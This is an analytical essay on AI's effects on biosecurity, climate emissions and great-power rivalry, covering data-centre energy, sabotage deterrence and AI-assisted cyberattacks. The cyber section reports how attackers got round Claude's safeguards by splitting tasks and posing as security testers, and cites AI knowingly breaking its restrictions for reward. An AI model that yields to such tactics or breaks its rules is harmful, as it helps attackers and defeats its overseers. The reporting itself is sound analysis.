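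Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not, yet two of the non-specialist teams produced better plans than all the specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With six teams, however, the two best would both be non-specialists 20% of the time by chance alone. The exercise also measured only planning, since the teams did not grow any rice. It was Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was getting close to CB-2, because a system that can replace a rare expert in defence may be able to do so in attack.

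Faster planning isn't enough to deliver vaccines quickly. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of those eleven months, so an AI that produced a perfect design in a minute would have saved only a few days. AI could save much more time if scientists used it before an outbreak to design and test vaccines against whole families of viruses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of discovering a new threat. That would also require factories and trial sites that are ready before an outbreak.

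AI could help sooner by detecting outbreaks earlier. If infections double every five days, health officials who notice an outbreak two weeks earlier face about a seventh as many infections. AI can search hospital records and genetic data from sewage for unusual patterns, though finding a virus in samples still depends on people collecting them. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) describes AI as already changing how people build disease surveillance.

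Companies that make DNA to order can help stop an attack before it starts by screening each request against a list of dangerous sequences. AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on the list, but Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* reports that updated software now catches 97% of threats. In its April tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could not reliably design DNA that both worked and got past screening. Whether every supplier screens may matter more than how accurately they do it, because one careless supplier weakens the whole system. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in DNA screening and in American rules on risky research.

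These measures work best against individuals. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis of nine layers of defence. It concludes that cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but that governments must rely mostly on deterrence to keep other states from using such weapons. States have their own laboratories and scientists. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-funded state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

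AI is likely to speed up attackers' and defenders' thinking more than their physical work. An attacker still has to succeed in a laboratory, but defenders have to test a vaccine on thousands of people, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. If both start at the same time, defenders will probably be slower. But defenders can start years before an attack, and some protections, such as better ventilation and stocks of good masks, work against many airborne diseases, so nobody needs to know which one is coming. FAS recommends delaying broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers while strengthening defences. The delay may be short, because models that anyone can download often lack safeguards and keep improving. Its value depends on how much governments strengthen defences in that time.

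## Climate change: energy accounts and emissions models

Climate change is already happening, and analysts can count the emissions that cause it, whereas nobody can directly observe the risk of an engineered epidemic. AI affects climate change in four ways. Data centres use electricity, much of which still comes from coal and gas. People use AI to run power grids, factories and vehicles, which can raise or lower emissions. AI could also make the economy grow faster, and larger economies tend to use more energy. Finally, AI can help people adapt to warming, for example by forecasting storms.

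*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI and the environment, of which 82% were positive about AI. Most of the studies looked at particular applications, often tools designed to help the environment, and 92% of these studies were positive. Only 11% of the 523 considered wider effects, such as changes in how much people consume, and about half of those were positive. The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI will reduce emissions.

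### The electricity that data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. According to its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its 2025 report projected 945 TWh, so the forecast hardly changed despite a year of enormous investment. Shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. The new projection implies growth of about 14% a year. If growth continued at 17%, data centres would use roughly 1,060 TWh in 2030.

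Emissions from electricity are the amount used multiplied by the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, 945 TWh would release 378 billion kg, or about 0.38 billion tonnes. Worldwide energy-related emissions were 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), so data-centre emissions would be equal to about 1% of that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Ten years of data-centre emissions at the 2030 level would therefore add less than 0.002°C.

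The result depends heavily on where the electricity comes from. The IEA expects grids to get cleaner, so its own estimate for 2035 is only about 0.35 billion tonnes, even though data centres will probably use more electricity by then. If companies adopt AI rapidly, the figure could reach 0.5 billion tonnes, according to an article in the energy magazine RiEnergia. These totals cover everything data centres do, including storing email and streaming video, so AI's share is smaller. But they leave out emissions from backup generators and chip manufacturing.

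Worldwide averages can also hide what developers build in individual countries. In the United States, many plan to install gas-fired generators on site rather than wait for a grid connection. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas might power data centres by 2030. Generators at the top of that range, running constantly, would produce about 237 TWh a year, a quarter of what all data centres are expected to use.

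Ordinary chatbot questions account for very little of this energy use. If people replaced every internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Total use still rises because more people use AI and because newer uses need more energy. Making videos or having an AI work through a long task by itself can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer.

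### Possible savings in power, food and transport

One per cent of emissions is small enough that AI could offset it by cutting emissions elsewhere. The most prominent estimate, in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), is that AI could cut annual emissions in three sectors by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035, compared with a future in which governments keep their announced climate pledges. The figures include all greenhouse gases, converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent.

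| Sector | What AI is supposed to do | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get up to 20% more electricity from the same solar panels and wind turbines | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Improve the taste and texture of substitutes and, in the higher estimate, bring their price down to that of meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Get people to share vehicles, make batteries cheaper and find better places for chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |

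The IEA estimates that the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps added since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. To reach Stern and colleagues' lowest figure, AI would have to avoid slightly more than that within a decade.

One method for estimating how far AI could spread products such as meat substitutes starts by rating each product on price, appeal and ease of access, using a five-colour scale. An S-shaped curve, in which a product spreads slowly, then quickly, then levels off, converts the ratings into a market share. The ratings are then raised to reflect what AI might achieve, and the share is recalculated. The method estimates how market share would change if AI made these products much better or cheaper, but it provides no evidence that AI will do so.

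The food estimate is the most doubtful. In the highest case, meat and dairy substitutes reach 27–50% of the market by 2035, instead of 8–14%. Food accounts for more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes, and without it the range shrinks to 2.3–2.4 billion. The power estimate is also ambitious, because better forecasting doesn't increase the amount of wind. Most of the gain would have to come from electricity that grid operators now waste because they can't use or store it at the right time.

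The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report, gives a lower figure for emissions savings of 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. The figure covers only existing applications, such as heating controls that save around 10% of a building's energy and route planning that saves 5 to 10% of a vehicle's fuel. It excludes food and any breakthroughs that AI might bring. The savings would still be four times the emissions the agency expects from data centres, but it warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure that these applications spread widely. When the agency surveyed energy companies for its 2026 update, the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills.

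Stern and colleagues estimated that data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions, which is more than the IEA expected. Underestimating AI's electricity use therefore doesn't explain their conclusion that savings could exceed the added emissions. A bigger problem is that they left out any increase in consumption that AI might cause.

### When efficiency raises energy use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Economists call this a rebound effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency has to improve, and people have to want considerably more of the product when it gets cheaper. Computing has met both conditions for decades.

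He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, use a simple formula for the effect on existing activities:

new energy use = old energy use × (1 - η) × (1 + ε)

Here η is the gain in efficiency and ε is the growth in activity. Suppose AI cuts the fuel needed for each delivery by 20%. If deliveries grow by 10%, fuel use falls by 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If they grow by 25%, the saving disappears, and if they grow by 40%, fuel use rises by 12%.

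He and colleagues applied the formula to the United States, assuming that people eventually use AI for every task it could help with. Energy use falls by about 64 TWh a year in commercial buildings, where cheaper heating doesn't make people want much more of it. But it rises by 366 TWh in industry and 328 TWh in commercial transport. The net increase is about 630 TWh, with a 90% range of 150 to 1,200, compared with 176 TWh for American data centres in 2023.

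If this is right, most analysts are studying the smaller part of AI's energy use. But nobody has measured rebound from AI in these sectors, so He and colleagues borrowed values from studies of other technologies. At the midpoints of their ranges for transport, AI makes the affected activity about 20% more efficient and increases it by about 70%. Earlier research on road transport found that extra driving cancels about 32% of the expected saving in the long run, which would leave a saving of about 14% instead of an increase. The rebound from AI could be larger because a driverless lorry saves the driver's wage as well as some fuel, which could make haulage much cheaper. The study is a good reason to measure energy use outside data centres, but I would not rely on its total.

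AI can also help produce fossil fuels. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) points out that oil companies can use the same efficiency gains as wind farms, and that cheaper extraction would increase demand for oil and gas. Neither Stern and colleagues' estimate nor the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes subtracts the resulting emissions.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) goes further and argues that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in expansion, which increases overall environmental harm. That is too strong as a general rule. Office heating is a counterexample in He and colleagues' results, and a company can also expand by selling something that uses little energy.

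### What very fast growth would do

The effect of moderate AI-driven growth on energy demand looks small. The IEA estimates that such growth would raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. It expects most of the extra output to come from rich countries' knowledge-based services, which use relatively little energy. In its analysis, energy policy and technology matter much more than the economic boost from AI.

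This estimate doesn't cover the explosive growth in some economic models. In 2025 the world economy grew by about 3.1% and energy-related emissions by 0.4%, so emissions per dollar of output fell by about 2.6%. The table shows what would happen if output grew faster.

| Economic growth per year | Emissions after ten years, if emissions per dollar keep falling by 2.6% a year | Yearly fall in emissions per dollar needed to halve emissions in ten years |
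|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 4% higher | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2 times as high | 15% |
| 30% | 10.6 times as high | 28% |

The last row can't be a realistic forecast, because companies couldn't increase the supply of coal, oil and gas tenfold in ten years. Either growth would slow or most of the new energy would have to come from other sources. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) speculates that AI could create value mostly by organising production better, so that output grows with little extra energy. But in the models with the fastest growth, machines do physical work as well as thinking. An economy that doubles its factories and robots every few years would need much more energy than one that doubles only its software.

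Fast growth would also make it easier to cut emissions. Robots could build solar farms and nuclear plants, and AI might design cheaper ones. A richer world could also afford to remove carbon dioxide from the air. At an assumed $200 a tonne, removing the 38.4 billion tonnes emitted in 2025 would cost $7.7 trillion, about 7% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. In an economy ten times as large, the same removal would cost less than 1% of output.

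Governments won't necessarily pay for what they can afford. Data-centre developers are turning to gas now because they can't get grid connections fast enough, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. In a boom, companies could do the same on a much larger scale, first building whatever power supply is quickest and adding cleaner sources later. It is therefore uncertain whether very fast growth would raise or lower warming in the long run, but emissions seem likely to rise early on unless governments prevent it.

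### Forecasting storms and floods

The evidence that AI can help people adapt is stronger, because forecasters can check a prediction against the weather a few days later. In 2025, Google DeepMind released an AI model for forecasting hurricanes, and the US National Hurricane Center consulted it alongside its other tools. The model predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic storms more accurately than traditional models that simulate the physics of the atmosphere.

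A more accurate forecast of a storm's path shrinks the area that officials have to warn. Suppose one forecast typically misses a storm's position by 300 km and a better one by 210 km. The better forecast roughly halves the area where officials should expect the storm, so they can avoid evacuating many people unnecessarily. However, one season is a small sample, and AI models learn from past weather, which may be a worse guide as the climate changes.

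Stern and colleagues report that Google's FloodHub predicts floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries. They put flood damage at $50 billion a year and imply that warnings would let people avoid it. Warnings can save lives and movable property, but not houses or rice fields. To act on them, people also need roads, shelters and officials they trust. Better forecasts don't slow sea-level rise, and coastal cities will still need to build sea walls or move people elsewhere.

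Some forms of adaptation to climate change, such as cooling, use a lot of energy. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the news site Carbon Brief about the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that demand for cooling overtakes demand for heating this year. Cooling also accounts for 40% of the expected growth over the next decade in useful energy, meaning the heat, cold, light and motion that people get from fuel and electricity.

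### Climate damage as a strain on governments

Climate change could also make AI harder to govern. A government dealing with floods, failed harvests and refugees has less money and attention for inspecting AI companies. If it expects shortages, it may also be less willing to make agreements with rivals. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report, which includes Garcia's discussion of military AI, lists climate change and military AI among the largest global risks and calls these risks interconnected. That fits the research on polycrisis, but it doesn't show how strongly climate change affects AI governance.

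The closest evidence comes from research on climate and armed conflict. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues collected judgements from 11 experts who had often disagreed in earlier work. The experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the previous century, and thought poverty and weak government had mattered much more. They gave a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk, and a 26% chance that 4°C would.

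These estimates mostly concern conflict within countries, and the most vulnerable countries are poor. The United States and China, whose companies build the leading AI models, can absorb far more damage. Climate change would probably affect their AI policy indirectly, through migration, food prices or disputes with neighbours. Shocks also don't always make governments less capable. According to Evans, the IEA's director thinks the 2026 energy crisis over the Strait of Hormuz is "turbocharging" the switch to electricity. A war caused that crisis, but governments could react similarly to a climate disaster.

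Climate damage is a more serious problem for AI governance if AI develops slowly, because the world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree a decade. If AI overtakes human experts before 2030, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, governments will have to manage it in nearly the same climate as today's. If that takes until 2050, the world could be more than half a degree warmer.

AI may currently be distracting people from climate change more than climate change is distracting them from AI. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) says AI has raced to the front of the global conversation. Public attention isn't the same as government effort, but officials and donors have to choose what to work on.

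### Whether climate policy can wait for AI

Someone who expects AI to make clean energy and carbon removal very cheap could argue that expensive cuts in emissions are now less urgent. A government could let emissions continue for a few years, then use the new technology to cut them quickly and remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air.

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so delaying cuts adds to the total. If the world held emissions at their 2025 level for ten years before starting the cuts it could have started at once, it would emit an extra 384 billion tonnes, causing about 0.17°C of extra warming. Much of that warming would last for centuries unless people removed the carbon. At $200 a tonne, removal would cost about $77 trillion, which would be hard for today's world to pay but might be easy for a vastly richer one. Removal also would not bring back extinct species or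 quickly rebuild melted ice sheets.

The delay would also come when warming is already expected to pass 1.5°C. Evans reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the IEA still puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Even in the agency's scenario for limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100, temperatures first reach 1.7°C and stay above 1.5°C for decades.

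Waiting for advanced AI is therefore a bet on both when it will arrive and how useful it will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only about a 40% chance that AI would outperform most professionals at non-physical work by 2050. Even if it arrived much sooner, people would still have to obtain permits for power stations and build them. Waiting for help that didn't come would also do more harm than preparing unnecessarily, since solar farms and stronger grids would be useful for running data centres anyway.

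The argument works better as advice about where to spend the next dollar. Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from climate change, and a donor who accepts his figures and cares mainly about human extinction has good reason to fund AI safety first. But a government also has to care about heatwaves, failed harvests and flooded coastal cities, which can do enormous harm without threatening extinction.

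Climate policy also affects whether AI reduces emissions. A carbon price would give companies a reason to adopt the energy-saving tools that the IEA says are not spreading on their own. A firm limit on total emissions would go further, because companies could then use AI to produce more only if their emissions didn't rise.

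## Great-power rivalry, cyberattacks and failures of infrastructure

Analysts have much less to measure when they ask whether rivalry over AI could start a war than when they count emissions or compare volunteers in a laboratory. No country has yet fought a war to stop another from leading in AI, so the literature consists mostly of strategic argument. Cyberattacks and large computer failures have happened, but often the only account comes from the victim or the AI developer.

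### Why an expected lead could tempt a state to attack

Two states in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. A settlement is much harder to reach if one state is about to become far stronger, since it could later break any promise it makes now.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Other governments might attack the United States while they still can if they fear it will use advanced AI to gain a decisive and permanent advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that such a government values peace on today's terms at 50 points, attacking at 40, and life under American domination at 10. If waiting carries a chance p of domination, it is worth 50 − 40p on average, so attacking looks better once p exceeds 25%.

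A government has to believe three things before p gets that high: that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the government gives each a 50% chance, p is 12.5% and it waits. At 70% each, p is 34% and it attacks. It could start a war even if all three beliefs were wrong. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can really do.

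The United States could promise restraint, but Patell and Guest think public pledges would be weak. A damaged reputation may look trivial next to permanent dominance, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Leaders could also be replaced, or change their minds once they had the power. A pledge is more likely to work on a government that is merely unsure, because it only has to bring p below the level at which that government would attack.

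A treaty would be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, point out that military and civilian AI are often the same product, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware.

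The example above makes war look more attractive than it would be between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. If an attack would probably bring nuclear retaliation and was worth only 5 points, even certain domination by the rival would be better than attacking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying a rival's programme. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

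Older cases of preventive attack give mixed evidence. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The state that is ahead in AI may be more likely to attack than the state that is behind. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely overall, but relatively more likely when a state attacks to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it attacks to prevent one. This is plausible because a state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that is behind has to guess.

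The more likely danger is that an AI race makes an existing dispute worse. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments could turn this fear into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect any major power to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and finally to bombing them. If every state knows this, none has much reason to seek such dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction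 (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when a rival should act. Sabotage might only delay a project, because its owners could rebuild or move to another site. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that took this seriously might prefer to risk an American lead.

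Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state would sabotage a rival before the rival succeeded, so it wouldn't need to survive an attack and retaliate. They also propose a red line, which a state would cross by using a large fleet of AI systems to develop the next generation of AI without human help.

It would be hard to tell from outside when a project had crossed that line, as *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic gives this objection some support, because METR had access to internal data and was still very unsure how much AI progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement about a project that was trying to hide.

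Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that goes ahead still has a one-in-five chance of success, compared with none if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection and would reveal that state's intentions. That might slow the project, but a government that has just learned its rival is determined to dominate it may also be closer to war.

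According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But weak protection makes it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal a model.

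Others at RAND favor making sabotage and racing less worthwhile. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become better at withstanding attacks on its AI industry. A country that expects to get through a rival's breakthrough intact has less reason to strike first.

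The sabotage proposal is more convincing as a prediction that governments will spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects than as a plan for keeping the peace. Spy agencies would readily prepare such attacks, but stable deterrence would require red lines, inspections and trust that the two countries don't yet have.

### Chips, distillation and talks

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, tightening and loosening the rules several times. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but exempts technology already public through research papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

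The two countries also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. According to "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (Reuters, November 2026), Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the American government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

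If distillation works that well, a lasting American lead is less likely, and so is a war to prevent one. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A three-month lead would matter much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly, which is why Hendrycks doesn't find such small gaps reassuring. Successful restrictions on chips and distillation would widen the gap.

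None of these measures proves that either government is racing towards superintelligence. Countries also use export controls to protect ordinary industries, and Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue".

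By November the governments were also planning to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The same month, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

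The summit is good evidence that rivals can cooperate, but an incident channel does little to stop a race. It would be most useful in a crisis that neither side wanted, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and attacking computers in the other country. Without a warning, that country's government might reasonably think the attack was deliberate.

### What AI can do in a cyberattack

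A campaign of sabotage would probably begin with cyberattacks, and AI has become much better at these. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. But the simulated company had no staff defending its network, and setting off alarms did not count against the model, so the result may not hold for a well-defended target.

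These abilities soon reach models that anyone can download. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution undid only a small part of one generation's progress. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) suggests that defenders have about that long to prepare once a closed model gains a new ability.

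Attackers have already used AI in real operations. *Disrupting the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check its results. Anthropic could see only the attackers who used its own product, and the case doesn't show how common such attacks are.

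AI systems can also break rules without an attacker telling them to. Rendall and colleagues say that AI sometimes knowingly violates its restrictions to get a reward. As evidence, they cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The contestants' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. In November 2026 the security company Calif said it had used AI to help find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on.

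People remain vulnerable to a software flaw until they install the fix, and attackers can learn where to look from the fix's announcement. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, and a company needs 40 days to test and install the fix. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the company is exposed for 37 days unless it also works faster. It can save time by testing less, but then the fix is more likely to break something.

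Better hacking could make war more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems, and so overestimate its strength. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the same uncertainty could make leaders slightly more cautious, because they could never be sure that a complicated military operation would work. His argument assumes both sides are about equally vulnerable. If one side could reliably disable the other's communications while protecting its own, it would have more reason to attack.

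### Seven failures in seven days

Computer systems also fail without an attack. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of outages in the United States and elsewhere led many people to suspect a common cause. The table is based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026).

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
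|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines' systems | A separate outage |
| 16 November | Payments through JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
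| 17 November | Apple's App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins to Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, later attributed to security fixes |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that its outage did not come from AI or AI agents.

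Only the NSA's outage has a documented link to AI. In October, experts used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and urged organisations to install fixes at once. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency attributed the outage to routine maintenance, which is consistent with his account if the maintenance included installing the fixes.

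Even here AI is a distant cause. The flaws already existed, and without AI an attacker might have found them first and broken in, which could well have done more harm than a day offline.

The same explanation doesn't fit Microsoft's outage, because Microsoft began installing its faulty network fix in the summer, before the October warning about PHP. Microsoft has not said what the fix was for. It might have been a response to some other flaw, but nobody has produced evidence of this. The official warning about Java came on 17 November, too late to explain anything that failed earlier in the week.

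### How a cluster can arise by chance

The likelihood that seven failures in a week are a coincidence depends on how often such failures normally happen. If failures are independent and average one a week, the chance that a year contains at least one calendar week with seven or more is about 0.4%. The chance rises to 21% if they average two a week and 83% if they average three. These chances are higher if the seven days can start on any day of the week.

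The average depends on what counts as a failure. Outages that ground a country's flights are very rare, but if trouble signing in to a hotel's website counts, there could be several failures every week. The Marriott problem might have attracted little notice if journalists and the public had not been looking for more failures after those at Microsoft and in aviation.

The news coverage shows how such a list can grow. On 19 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues wrote about failures "over the past week alone". A version published ten days later covered "this month alone" and added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system to its opening paragraph. The reporters made clear that the CIA case was an attack and the others apparently weren't, but a reader who saw only the opening might easily take the attack and the failures for parts of one event.

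A failure with a common cause usually leaves clearer evidence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. The machines all ran the same software, failed in the same way and recovered once technicians removed the faulty file. The organisations in the November list reported different faults on different days.

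The November failures did spread in a more limited sense, because they affected people who had no control over the system that failed. JPMorgan's bug delayed payments for people sending money to its customers, and airlines were still recovering after the aviation network came back.

### What one case can establish

If Clayton's account is right, the NSA's outage shows that AI can contribute to a failure without malfunctioning or helping an attacker. One case can't show how common this is. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many urgent fixes organisations installed and how many caused failures, including small failures that never reached the news.

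The number of fixes could matter more than the quality of each one. If one urgent fix in a thousand causes an outage, and AI leads organisations to install five times as many, these outages will also increase fivefold, even though each fix is no riskier. The total danger could still fall if the fixes prevented enough attacks.

Repeated recoveries are also weak evidence that society could survive a much larger failure. In November, the organisations could repair their systems while electricity, telephones and most other services still worked. A failure that took out several of these at once would be much harder to fix, because repair crews depend on them too. Governments could study this danger by running exercises in which hospitals, banks and power companies all lose the same software on the same day. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist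 Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and argues that countries which recover well could gain an advantage over those that only build AI quickly.
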